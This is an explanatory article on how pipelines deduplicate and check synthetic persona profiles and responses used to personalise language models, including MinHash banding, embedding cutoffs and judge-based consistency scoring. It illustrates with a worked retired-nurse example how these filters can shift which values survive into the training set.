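# Filtering and validating synthetic profiles and the responses written to fit them

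## What is filtered, and at which points

Synthetic profile data is used to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to adapt their answers to what real users say they care about. Each item has three parts: a profile, which is a short text or record describing a person's background, preferences or values; a request that such a person might make; and a profile-conditioned response, which is an answer written to suit both the profile and the request. Usually a language model writes most or all of this. Before training, developers run the items through filters, which are rules or model decisions that keep or reject an item.

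### Why developers invent people, and what goes wrong

A profile commonly reaches a model as a system message, the text before a conversation that tells the model how to behave. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) proposed stating a user's values in this message, because gathering preference data from each user and retraining a model for each one costs too much at the scale of commercial models. In early experiments, they found that open-source models did not adapt well to such messages. They suspected that the models had seen only one uniform message in training, such as "You are a helpful assistant". So they had GPT-4 Turbo write the Multifaceted Collection, a large set of different system messages with matching responses, and trained on it. Collections of invented people, which many papers call personas, can be much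 larger. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that the big ones contain hundreds of thousands to millions of profiles.

Text produced at that scale is repetitive. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) give direct evidence from profile data in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, where they measured the variety of invented profiles that they then used for training. They used entropy, which is zero when every profile has the same value for an attribute and rises as the values spread out. For country of birth, the invented profiles scored 0.92, against 4.33 for the real participants in PRISM, a survey dataset. For religion, the figures were 0.40 and 1.55. The invented profiles came from a plain prompt with varied random seeds, and a more elaborate generator can do better. *Persona Generators* (2026) reports large gains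 from generation code optimised to cover the range of possible traits and opinions. Text can also repeat small details when the main facts differ. The life stories in *Synonymix* (2026) kept using the same "fluorescent lamp" and "kitchen floor", even after the researchers prompted for less probable outputs.

Models also contradict themselves within a single profile, often enough that *Synthia* (2025), a project that builds personas from social media posts, used a language model to mark and count inconsistent passages. Models also ignore parts of the profiles they are given. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models profiles with 26 attributes each and asked for self-introductions. On average, 89% of the introductions mentioned gender and 86% country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. The low figures do not entirely reflect model failure, because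 real people also leave their class out of introductions and the count relied on keywords. The study tested role-play rather than training data, but a model that omits age and class from an introduction may well ignore them when giving advice.

### One profile, three responses

Take an invented case. A model has written this profile:

> She is a 67-year-old retired ward nurse, widowed, with two grown sons. Her 90-year-old mother lives with her. She believes duty to family comes before what any one member would choose for themselves. She likes plain advice.

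The request is whether she should move her mother into a care home. Here is a response that fits:

> You see her care as your job, so the question is where she'll be cared for properly. If she needs lifting at night or has started to wander, one person can't manage it, and you'll know from the wards what happens when someone tries. Choosing a home ten minutes away, where you visit every day and speak up for her to the staff, can be a way of doing your duty. It would help to have her needs assessed, get a firm answer from your sons about what they'll take on, and ask her what frightens her about moving.

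A generic response would suit almost anyone who asked:

> This is a very personal decision, and there is no right answer. Your mother's medical needs, her wishes and the cost all matter, and so does your own wellbeing. Visiting several homes and speaking to her doctor may help.

And a caricature:

> As a nurse and a daughter, you know that family is everything. You spent your career caring for strangers, so how could you hand your own mother over to strangers now? Duty has always come first for you. It would be better to keep her at home, in the care of a devoted nurse.

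Profile fit is the degree to which a response reflects the profile it was written for. In the fitting response, the nurse's value determines what the question is, and her working life comes up only at the one point where it affects the answer. The caricature repeatedly mentions her nursing and her sense of duty but doesn't address how ill the mother is. A reader who holds the value more strictly than most might still object that the fitting response persuades her to accept the care home, so fit is a matter of judgement even in an easy case.

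*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) gives a definition that separates the three. It compares a text written for a persona with the default text a model writes on the same topic for an unspecified "person". If a classifier cannot tell the two apart, the text is not a caricature; this describes the generic response in the care-home case. If it can, the text is a caricature when it also leans towards words typical of the persona and away from words typical of the topic. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 wrote mostly about identity when writing about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person.

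Later work on personalised assistants describes the same two failures. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places them on one scale, from under-personalisation, where a model neglects helpful facts about the user, to over-personalisation. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) adds that an assistant can recall the right fact and still use it too often, too explicitly or in the wrong setting. Training on profiles can itself teach a model to misuse facts in this way. One model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned framed an answer about hazardous incidents around the user's liking for *Barbie*.

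### Four filters in order

The candidate pool is the generator's full output before any filtering, and the surviving set is what remains after all the filters and goes into training. The sequence below is a composite, since published pipelines tend to use some of these filters, merge others and vary the order.

**Deduplication** compares items and removes near-duplicates, items whose similarity to another exceeds a chosen cutoff. Wang and colleagues, for example, turned their test queries into embeddings (lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings) and set the cutoff at 0.7, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Suppose the pool holds a second retired nurse, also 67 and widowed, who believes that what each person chooses for themselves comes before duty to family. The two profiles share nearly every word but express opposite values, so a score based on shared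 words would treat them as copies. An embedding might or might not separate them. The filter has no information about which sentence in a profile matters or whether a profile it deletes held an uncommon value. Matching on facts has the reverse weakness, because it would pass every one of the *Synonymix* stories with the lamp in it. If the developer also deduplicates responses, the generic answer may be removed, because the pool probably contains hundreds like it.

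**Contradiction and plausibility checks** examine one profile at a time. A contradiction check tests whether two statements in the profile can both be true, and a plausibility check tests whether the profile could describe a real person. The nurse's profile passes both, but plausibility checks can reject profiles of people who are realistic but unusual. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), a system for simulating dialogues, has a model validate each randomly assembled profile. Its prompt gives an 18-year-old consulting about elderly care as an example of a bad profile, though plenty of 18-year-olds look after a grandparent. If the nurse's profile gave her granddaughter's age instead of her own, but kept the mother figure upstairs and the sense of duty, this check would probably reject it.

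Some pipelines don't reject a profile just for being rare. In *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* (2025), a model labels each profile "natural", "rare but plausible" or "implausible", and the pipeline keeps the first two kinds.

Neither the consistency check nor the plausibility check detects stereotypes. The filter prompt in *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests the safety of companion chatbots, instructs the model to judge only internal consistency and real-world plausibility. A stereotyped persona, such as a dutiful female nurse, is easy for a model to invent and does well on both. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik and colleagues (2025) showed people ten personas written by human experts and ten generated by a language model. Participants found the model's personas more consistent, but also noted that they tended to follow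 stereotypes.

**General quality scoring** checks whether the response is clear, correct, safe and complete. The scorer is usually a judge, a language model that scores, compares or accepts texts. In many set-ups it reads the request and the response without the profile. The generic response then scores very well, while the fitting one looks presumptuous because it opens by telling a stranger that her mother's care is her job. Even a judge that has the profile may apply its own standard of good advice about ageing parents and mark the fitting response down for emphasising duty so much.

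**Profile fit** is the last filter. The judge reads the profile, request and response together, and the filter keeps responses that score above a threshold. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) screens data demonstrating single values for quality and for adherence to a written description of the value, though that data involves no invented people. A competent judge should reject the generic response here, but the caricature is harder to catch. *DeepPersona* (2025) includes attribute coverage among the ten scores it uses to evaluate personalised answers, and any judge that counts how much of the profile appears in the answer will tend to favour phrases like "as a nurse and a daughter".

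Some evidence suggests that models that follow a profile more faithfully also exaggerate it more. In Xiao and colleagues' personality tests, every model whose answers had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the assigned traits also separated personas assigned high and low levels of a trait by more than six standard deviations. Personality researchers call a gap of two standard deviations "huge". These were questionnaire answers, so the pattern may not hold for advice about care homes, but it is a reason to worry that a fit filter with a very high threshold could favor exaggerated responses.

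Fit can also be used to filter the profiles themselves. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) keeps a user's profile only if a judge given the profile predicts enough of that user's actual choices, with a cutoff of, for example, 0.8. This test requires a record of real choices, which doesn't exist for an invented person.

### Rejecting, repairing and regenerating

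An item that fails a filter can be rejected, repaired or regenerated. Rejecting it means deleting it, which shrinks the set. Repairing it means changing only the faulty part. Regenerating it means prompting the model for a replacement.

Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *System Message Generation for User Preferences using Open-Source Models*, do all three. Their pipeline adds system messages to existing questions and answers, many of them about mathematics and code, so its data is similar to profile data but not the same. A judge labels each phrase of a message as good, bad or missing, and the pipeline cuts the phrases that fail. A model then writes a new answer to suit the repaired message. Of 806,796 starting items, 72.7% remained with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and 96.2% with Qwen2.5 14B.

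Developers also repair data at other points. Li and colleagues remove repeated and contradictory descriptors from a user's record before a model writes the profile. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model that uses software tools, describes keeping an item in the training set but not training on the passages judged undesirable.

Repairing a profile instead of rejecting it can change what the profile is about. Suppose the nurse's profile also said that everyone should be free to decide how they live. A contradiction check flags the conflict with family duty, and the repair deletes one of the two sentences. The training set then gains either a person who puts duty first or one who puts choice first, depending on which sentence was deleted. Many real people hold both views, and neither repaired version describes them.

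Regenerating rejected items leaves the least evidence of how many were rejected. Luo and Laban's system draws new profiles until one passes, so each of their nine datasets has exactly 500 personas. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* likewise retries until it has 5,000 examples for each value. The final count is the same whether the pass rate (the share of items a filter keeps) was 95% or 40%, so a reader can recover the rate only if the developer logged the failures.

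### One wrong decision and a shifted set

If a filter wrongly rejects the nurse's profile, the training set loses one item out of many thousands. Developers can tolerate many such errors if they fall evenly across values. But if profiles that put duty first fail slightly more often than profiles that put choice first, the remaining set leans towards choice, even though each rejection may look reasonable to anyone who checks it.

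A reasonable rule can have this effect. *VISA* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite answers towards given values, discards the 15% of samples with the most unstable value scores, on the grounds that indistinct samples teach little. Its samples come from a dataset of human preferences, not from invented profiles. In the nurse's case, though, the same rule could discard mostly answers that weigh duty against choice and keep blunt answers on either side, because a scorer would rate the more balanced answers less consistently.

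Evidence on filtering has to show whether the values in the surviving set as a whole differ from those in the candidate pool, and whether the developer intended any difference. For example, a developer may want fewer profiles that excuse bribery, so a filter that removes them is working as intended.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, made a comparison close to the one needed here, although they tested generation rather than a filter. They turned answers from a large international values survey into training examples and checked whether the values were preserved. A classifier working from the original answers identified the respondent's country, out of five, 89.4% of the time. A second classifier, working from the generated examples, did so 78.0% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. The two classifiers used different kinds of input, so generation may not account for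 the whole drop. The spread of values within each country also stayed close to the survey's. The team stated that they aimed to keep the respondents' values as found, including the view that bribery is justifiable. For the nurse, the equivalent would be counts of duty-first and choice-first profiles before and after filtering, and a statement from the developer saying whether they wanted the gap.

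## How pipelines remove duplicate profiles

Pipelines look for duplicate profiles by comparing whole texts, short runs of words, embeddings or a few chosen fields. The method affects whether two profiles with the same background but opposite values count as duplicates.

### Exact copies and shared word sequences

The simplest method catches only exact copies. A program runs each profile through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical texts always produce the same number, so the program keeps one profile per number and deletes the rest. Exact hashing won't treat profiles with opposite values as duplicates, but it misses a copy in which the generator changed a single adjective.

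To catch near-duplicates, a program can break two profiles into overlapping sequences of, say, three words and compute their Jaccard similarity. This is the number of distinct sequences found in both profiles divided by the number found in at least one.

Suppose two 60-word profiles are identical except for one word in the middle, where one person "supports" stricter limits on immigration and the other "opposes" them. If no sequence repeats within a profile, each contains 58 different three-word sequences. The changed word appears in three of them, so the profiles share 55 sequences and each has three of its own. Together they contain 61 different sequences, so their similarity is 55/61, or about 0.90. A filter with a cutoff of 0.9 can therefore delete one profile as a near-duplicate.

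Longer profiles make this more likely. For a profile of n words, the same calculation gives (n − 5)/(n + 1), which is 0.81 at 30 words and 0.95 at 120. Developers add detail to make invented people more distinct, but each extra sentence that two profiles share reduces the effect of an opposing word on this measure.

Comparing single words instead of sequences creates a different problem, because it ignores word order. Ge and colleagues used this method for PersonaHub, the very large collection of one- or two-sentence descriptions they introduced in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024). They set a cutoff of 0.9, then applied an embedding filter, also at 0.9. For example, one profile might describe a retired nurse who believes that duty to family comes before what any one member would choose for themselves, while a second profile swaps the two halves of that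 belief. The profiles contain the same words, so their single-word similarity is 1. With three-word sequences, it is 27/43, or about 0.63, and the filter keeps both profiles.

### MinHash and banding

Comparing every pair of profiles is impractical for a large pool, since 40 million profiles make about 800 trillion pairs. MinHash replaces each profile with a short list of numbers called a signature. The program applies a hash function to every word sequence in the profile and records only the smallest result. It repeats this with other hash functions, so using 128 functions, for example, gives a signature of 128 numbers.

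For any one function, each sequence in the two profiles combined is equally likely to produce the smallest number. The two recorded numbers agree when both profiles contain the sequence that produces it, so the chance of agreement equals the Jaccard similarity. The share of the 128 positions that agree estimates this similarity.

Banding then finds likely pairs without comparing every pair of signatures. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and flags two profiles if their signatures agree on every number in at least one band. If the profiles have similarity s, a given band agrees with probability s^r. The probability that no band agrees is (1 − s^r)^b, so the probability of a flag is 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

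Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk (2026), in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization*, used 8 bands of 16 numbers, aiming for a cutoff of 0.9. They were building a corpus of about a million invented buyers for research on which brands chatbots recommend. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, which describes a system for testing products on simulated users, used 8 bands of 8 for the profiles they derived from real people. The formula gives these chances of a flag:

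| Jaccard similarity | 8 bands of 16 | 8 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% | 38% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 77% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 99% | over 99.9% |

With 8 bands of 16, the filter misses about a fifth of pairs at the intended cutoff and flags a fifth of pairs with a similarity of 0.8. It would have an 82% chance of flagging the "supports" and "opposes" profiles as duplicates. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk give a bound of roughly 0.02 on false positives, but the formula gives a rate that low only for pairs with a similarity of about 0.69 or less.

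A wrong flag does little harm if the program then compares the two full signatures. Li, Hao and colleagues also require an estimated similarity of 0.95, so their looser banding mostly adds computing time. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk describe no second check. If they deleted profiles on the flag alone, they lost some whose similarity to their match was well below 0.9.

### Embeddings and opposed statements

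Filters based on word overlap miss paraphrases such as "retired ward nurse" and "former hospital nurse, now on a pension", which have only one word in common. Comparing embeddings can catch these. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk ran MinHash first, then removed pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

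Embeddings mostly capture topic, so a filter that relies on them can mistake a statement's opposite for a duplicate. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Across nine embedding models, similarity to the original ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation and from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase. At a cutoff of 0.9, six of the nine would have kept the paraphrase as a separate text and treated the negation as a duplicate.

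That was only one example. Cao's larger test, which used sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity, gave less lopsided results. The models placed a sentence closer to its partner than to its own negation 77% of the time when people had rated the pair as nearly equivalent, and about half the time when they had rated it as only roughly similar.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the high scores to embedding models learning to represent words by their context. A statement and its denial often have much the same context.

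Embedding models can also miss opposition between opinions that don't use the word "not". Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) reported in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* that common embedding models group texts well by topic but are poor at separating opposing views on the same topic. Newer and larger models have the same weakness. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested how well models retrieve arguments for or against a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best performer, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Further training cut that to 2%, but on one test set it also raised the share that took the requested side on the wrong topic, from 5.6% to 12.9%. A deduplication filter built on the retrained model might separate the two nurses more reliably, but it could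 also score people as similar because they both oppose something.

Embeddings do reflect negation, but negating a sentence usually changes too little of its wording to lower the similarity score much. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that a negation often adds only one word, while a paraphrase rewrites much of the sentence. In the audit's comparisons that did not control for this difference, reversing a statement appeared to move its embedding less than restating it in all 180 cases. In its controlled comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 cases.

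This corrects the explanation, but the risk for deduplication remains, because a generator that reuses a profile and changes only the value makes this kind of small edit. None of these experiments used profiles, though. A profile has more text than a headline, and the extra shared sentences would probably raise the score of an opposed pair further.

### Matching on selected fields

If profiles are records with named fields, developers can choose which fields to compare when looking for duplicates. Li, Hao and colleagues sampled synthetic records with 1,290 fields each from a network of statistical links between attributes. They selected 14 high-entropy fields, meaning fields whose values are well spread out, from across the subject areas. They treated records that matched on all 14 as duplicates and kept one from each matching group.

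This method is fast, and anyone with the list of fields can work out which profiles it will merge. If one of the 14 fields records a person's view of family duty, the method always keeps the two nurses as separate profiles. Otherwise, it merges them, along with any other profile that matches theirs on those 14 fields, however much they differ on the remaining 1,276.

The profiles derived from real people instead went through exact hashing and MinHash, using field-and-value entries rather than word sequences. The one-word problem also occurs here. Two records that each have 100 filled fields and differ in one have a similarity of 99/101, or 0.98, which is above the 0.95 cutoff. The filter treats that field the same whether it records a favourite sport or a core value.

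### How much the filters removed

Published losses vary enormously. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, built profiles to generate training data for hate speech detectors. They prompted GPT-4o to infer a likely author from each of 305,616 hateful posts on the message board 4chan, and then removed near-duplicates among the resulting profiles. Their losses and those of the other two projects were:

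| Project | Method and cutoff | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk | MinHash, 0.9 | about 40 million | about 4.2 million | 89.5% |
| Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk | embeddings, 0.9 | about 4.2 million | about 1 million | 76.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | embeddings, 0.9 | 305,616 | 257,473 | 15.7% |
| Li, Hao and colleagues, from real people | exact hash and MinHash, 0.95 | 2.26 million | 2.22 million | 1.8% |
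| Li, Hao and colleagues, synthetic | match on 14 fields | 10.00 billion | 9.75 billion | 2.5% |

An embedding similarity cutoff of 0.9 removed 76% of one pool and 16% of another, so the cutoff alone is a poor measure of how strict a filter is. The buyer pool drew on four public collections, including PersonaHub, while each profile in the 4chan pool came from a separate post. The range of scores also depends on the embedding model, so changing the model while keeping the cutoff changes the filter. In Cao's tests, models from the E5 family gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that people had rated as unrelated, while most other models scored such pairs between 0.2 and 0.8.

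The timing of deduplication also matters. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk removed duplicates from short descriptions, then had a language model expand each remaining one into a full record with goals, worries and a life story. They list no deduplication after that step, so any repetition introduced by the expansion is still in the corpus.

Developers mostly set cutoffs by inspection. *ELTEX* (Razmyslovich, Murasheva and colleagues, 2025), which generated social media messages about cyberattacks, used 0.9 because 0.8 removed too many valid variations in pilot runs. Unusually, it also reports counts by class. The filter kept about 73% of the generated messages about attacks and 69% of the general ones, compared with 88% and 95% of the real messages collected. Although these are messages rather than profiles, the results show that the same filter and cutoff can keep a larger share of one class in generated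 text and of the other in real text. *Building Responsible, Emotion-Driven Synthetic Dialogue Datasets*, which used embeddings to deduplicate conversations written for invented people, reports only an overall figure of 12.4% removed.

### Why processing order matters

Zhang and colleagues used a greedy procedure that goes through the profiles one at a time and keeps each one only if its cosine similarity to every profile already kept is below 0.9. It never revisits a decision, so the result depends on the order of the profiles.

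The order in which the program processes profiles can change which ones it keeps. Three versions of the nurse might put duty first, put choice first, or give weight to both. The mixed version might have a similarity of 0.92 to each of the others, which have a similarity of 0.85 to each other. If the duty-first nurse comes first, the program keeps her and the choice-first nurse but deletes the mixed version. If the mixed version comes first, the program keeps only that one, leaving one nurse who is torn instead of two with firm views.

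The filter may process profiles in the order of the source files. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk joined their four collections into one pool. If their filter kept the earlier of two matching descriptions, the collections near the front would have lost fewer profiles. Shuffling the pool first removes that advantage, though chance then partly determines which profiles are kept. Li, Hao and colleagues use a fixed priority to choose which profile to keep from each group. This makes the result repeatable, but it can still favour one value if the priority is related to that value.

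### Wider coverage, lost frequencies

Duplicates are worth removing because a profile that appears a thousand times takes up a thousand training examples but teaches the model little after the first few. Random sampling from a pool with many duplicates mostly returns near-identical profiles. Zhang and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest point sampling, which repeatedly picks the profile least similar to those already chosen. They used each method to choose 2,285 profiles from their deduplicated 4chan set and a sample of PersonaHub. Farthest point sampling raised the average distance between a chosen profile and its nearest neighbour from 0.312 to 0.415. It also reduced the largest distance from any profile in the pool to the nearest chosen one, from 0.781 to 0.686. They report that more varied profiles also led to more varied generated text.

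Deduplication alone doesn't spread profiles evenly, because it can keep thousands of teachers if their profiles differ enough from one another. After two rounds of deduplication, three of the 511 industry labels in the buyer corpus still covered 60% of the profiles.

Deduplication erases the number of times a view appeared. Suppose a pool contains 90 near-identical profiles that put duty first and 10 that put choice first. A filter that separates the two views keeps one of each, so a nine-to-one majority becomes an even split. A filter that merges them keeps a single profile. If it chooses that profile at random, it keeps one that puts duty first nine times out of ten, so the original ratio roughly holds across many such groups. Merging opposing views therefore distorts the overall mix less than one might expect. The greater loss is the matched pair, two people alike in everything except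 the value, which is arguably the clearest training example of how that value should change a response.

The value of the lost ratio depends on its source. In an invented pool, the ratio largely reflects the generator's habits. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo's comparison with real survey participants suggests that these habits are a poor guide to real users, so removing copies discards little that a developer would want.

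Duplicates among profiles of real people are different, because each may represent another person who holds the same view. Li, Hao and colleagues based some of their profiles on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of adults in the United States. They filled in these profiles from 18 of the survey's variables and left every other field empty. Two respondents who gave the same answers on all 18 would therefore have identical records, and exact hashing would merge them into one, losing the agreement between people that a survey is meant to measure.

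A developer can easily preserve the information by storing, with each profile kept, the number of profiles it replaced. A developer can also restore known proportions afterwards. For their public release of about a million profiles, Li, Hao and colleagues chose synthetic records so that the whole set matched published population figures for age, region, gender identity and urban or rural residence as closely as possible. They did not match it to any figures on what people value.

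## How pipelines check that a profile is consistent and plausible

Besides removing duplicates, pipelines check individual profiles for contradictions and implausible details. These checks can flag a profile for three different reasons. It may describe someone who could not exist, such as a 30-year-old with 40 years' experience as a nurse. It may describe someone possible but rare, such as an 18-year-old who looks after a grandparent. Or it may describe someone whose values conflict, such as a retired nurse who believes in both free choice and family duty.

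Only the impossible profile is faulty. One person can hold both of the nurse's beliefs, even if they recommend different care for her mother.

Checks confuse these cases when they give a single verdict on how realistic a profile seems. Luo and Laban's prompt, which uses the young carer as an example, treats rare profiles as impossible. A prompt for finding contradictions is more likely to flag conflicting values, because the two sentences look opposed. A written rule about named fields is less prone to either mistake because its author must specify exactly which combination to forbid, but it catches only faults that someone anticipated.

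### Separating rare from impossible

Li, Hao and colleagues designed their generator to allow rare combinations of attributes in synthetic records but avoid impossible ones. They linked the fields in a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links with no loops, because drawing every field separately could match a population's totals and still produce six-year-olds with doctorates. With a link from age to education, for example, the program draws age first and then draws education using probabilities that depend on age. The team added a link where a source, such as a survey, reported one attribute broken down by another. A language model also suggested links that they might have missed, and a person accepted or rejected each suggestion. The finished graph has 6,999 links and includes 18 hidden factors, such as financial security, which never appear in a record but make related fields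 vary together.

To fill in a field, the program gives each possible value a weight:

weight = base rate × adjustment × mask

The base rate is the value's share of the whole population. The adjustment raises or lowers this rate according to how common the value is among people who share the fields already drawn. The mask is 1 if the rules allow the combination and 0 if they forbid it. Dividing each weight by the total gives its probability.

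The paper illustrates this with invented numbers for the English proficiency of someone who lives in North America and whose primary language is English. "Native" has a base rate of 15%, but the figure is 60% among people whose primary language is English and 35% among North Americans. The adjustment is therefore (0.60 / 0.15) × (0.35 / 0.15), or 9.33, and the weight is 0.15 × 9.33, or 1.40. The same steps give the other rows:

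| Proficiency | Base rate | If primary language is English | If in North America | Adjustment | Mask | Weight | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | 10% | 0.022 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Basic | 30% | 8% | 20% | 0.178 | 1 | 0.053 | 2.8% |
| Fluent | 25% | 30% | 35% | 1.680 | 1 | 0.420 | 22.4% |
| Native | 15% | 60% | 35% | 9.333 | 1 | 1.400 | 74.7% |

Without the mask, the adjustment would still leave "None" with a weight of 0.0067 and a final probability of 0.35%, or about one such record in 280. The mask removes it completely. "Basic" is also unusual for this group, but no rule forbids it, so it still appears in about one record in 35.

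This design allows rare kinds of people but can make them too rare. In the example, 8% of people whose primary language is English have basic proficiency, as do 20% of North Americans, yet the combined figure is only 2.8%. Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if language and region are unrelated among people with the same proficiency. In practice they are related, so the calculation counts some of the same evidence twice. The designers can weaken a ratio by raising it to a power below 1, though the example doesn't do so.

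The same arithmetic could affect values. Suppose that few older people and few religious people put personal choice before family duty. The graph could then make older religious people who hold that view rarer in the candidate pool than in real life. Counting the rejected profiles would not reveal this, because it happens before any filter runs.

Li, Hao and colleagues assert the combinations their masks forbid instead of estimating them from data, so a mistaken rule removes every profile it covers. Their examples seem fairly safe. One excludes adult work histories for young children, another matches accessibility needs to health, and none concerns what a person values. But even the language rule depends on definitions, since someone who lost the use of language after a stroke might still give English as their primary language.

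### Why so few records failed

After generation, the team checked 10,002,288,277 records, some of them derived from real people, against 21 contradiction rules and rejected 239,310, or about one in 42,000.

The failure rate is probably low mainly because the masks had already blocked forbidden combinations, so the filter was mostly checking for faults that the generator couldn't produce. The 21 rules also cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly 831,000 possible pairs of a record's 1,290 fields. Finally, an empty field never breaks a rule, so the many incomplete records derived from real people are less likely to fail. The low failure rate therefore shows that the generator's output mostly met its own constraints, but it is much weaker evidence that the remaining records describe people who could exist.

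The paper doesn't split the rejections by type of record, but its later totals allow an estimate. If the synthetic pool started at exactly 10 billion records, 215,126 of them failed, or about 0.002%. The other 24,184 failures would then be among the 2,288,277 records derived from real people, a failure rate of 1.1%, or about 490 times the synthetic rate.

Extraction errors are the most likely explanation, since a language model filled in many of these records from Wikipedia biographies and Amazon reviews. But some of the rejected records may accurately describe unusual people whom the rules wrongly exclude. Reading a sample would show how many.

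### Asking a judge to find contradictions

Rule-based checks need named fields, so developers who write profiles as prose usually rely on a judge. *Synthia* used one to compare three sets of profiles. The first was its own set of first-person life stories, which a model wrote from people's posts on the social network Bluesky. The second came from Anthology, an earlier collection of life stories that a model wrote without source material. The third was PersonaChat, a set of short personas written by people.

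The researchers prompted the judge to find pairs of passages that visibly contradict each other. To choose a judge, they compared three models with human annotators on a subset of the profiles. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the annotators 69% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 61% and GPT-4.1 56%. The researchers chose Gemini and used it to measure contradictions, not to reject profiles.

| Profiles | With at least one contradiction | Contradictions per profile | Average length in words | Contradictions per 100 words |
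|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthology | 63% | 0.959 | 377 | 0.25 |
| *Synthia* | 18% | 0.221 | 311 | 0.07 |
| PersonaChat, written by people | 4% | 0.047 | 33 | 0.14 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. The paper labels the values in the first column (0.63, 0.18 and 0.04) as percentages, but they must be proportions, given how many contradictions the average Anthology profile contained.

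In the paper's figures, the human-written PersonaChat profiles are much more consistent than the model-written ones, but they are also only about a tenth as long, which leaves far less room for contradictions. Per 100 words, the PersonaChat profiles had about twice as many contradictions as the *Synthia* profiles. PersonaChat had so few contradictions that mistakes by the judge could also account for much of its total.

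Length can't explain why Anthology has more contradictions than *Synthia*, and grounding in real posts may not be the only cause. Anthology used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, at a high temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. *Synthia* used Gemma 3 27B at a temperature of 0.1. Some of Anthology's extra contradictions may come from this difference in randomness.

The paper's two printed examples also show how loosely people can use the word "contradiction". In the Anthology example, the narrator recalls that *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* came out around the same time. They came out 30 years apart, but a real person could easily make that mistake about film history. In the other example, the narrator was "born into a wealthy family" and wants to help immigrant parents with their living expenses, which is plausible because families can lose their money. The flagged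 sentence also expresses the narrator's sense of duty to their parents, so a filter that rejected this profile would remove one more person who values family duty.

Newer model judges can also give lower scores than people do. Li, Hao and colleagues had six people rate 100 records extracted from real sources, and the records averaged 4.54 out of 5 for internal consistency, the highest of the five qualities rated. Claude Opus 4.8 came within one point of the human average on 92% of these records, but GPT-5.5 did so on only 55%, its lowest rate for any of the five qualities. Across a set of 1,000 records, Claude's consistency scores averaged 3.93 and GPT-5.5's averaged 3.61.

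The people may have been too lenient because they saw only some of the fields, while the judges saw all of them. That doesn't explain the difference between the two judges, which received identical prompts. Replacing one judge with the other would probably change which records a pipeline rejects, even with the same cutoff.

### Consistent but unsupported

A consistent profile can still be wrong about the person it is based on. *Synthia* tested for this in 250 of its life stories. The researchers used a model to break each story into single claims and retrieve the most relevant posts for each claim. The model then labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand.

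The posts supported 57.6% of the claims when the generator had worked from fewer than 20 posts, and 75.3% when it had worked from more than 200. The published figures combine contradicted and unverifiable claims, so they don't show how many of the unsupported claims were false.

A contradiction check can't detect these additions. It may even favour them, because a model that fills gaps with conventional details can make a profile more coherent but less like the real person. Checking the profile against sources about the person avoids this problem, but isn't possible when the person is invented.

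### What a cutoff of 4 would discard

Some judges score coherence on a scale instead of listing contradictions. Lee and colleagues did this for the Multifaceted Collection, whose system messages describe how a user wants a model to answer rather than the user's life. For each of about 66,000 requests, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three sets of preferences covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness, then turned each set into a system message.

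Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model, rated a random 20,000 of these messages from 1 to 5, each alongside its request. It gave 68.8% of them a 4 or higher for relevance and specificity, and 85.6% a 4 or higher for coherence and naturalness. The team reported these figures as evidence of quality but didn't use them to filter the data.

Requiring a score of at least 4 for relevance and specificity would have discarded 31.2% of the sample, or 6,240 messages. The same cutoff for coherence and naturalness would have discarded 14.4%, or 2,880. Requiring both would have discarded between 31.2% and 45.6%, depending on how many messages fell short on both scores. Across the full collection of 196,956 messages, that is roughly 61,000 to 90,000.

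A five-point scale also gives a developer little control over how many messages the filter discards. A cutoff of 4 discarded 14.4% of them. The average score for coherence and naturalness was 4.01, so at most 44% of messages can have scored 5, and a cutoff of 5 would have discarded at least 56%.

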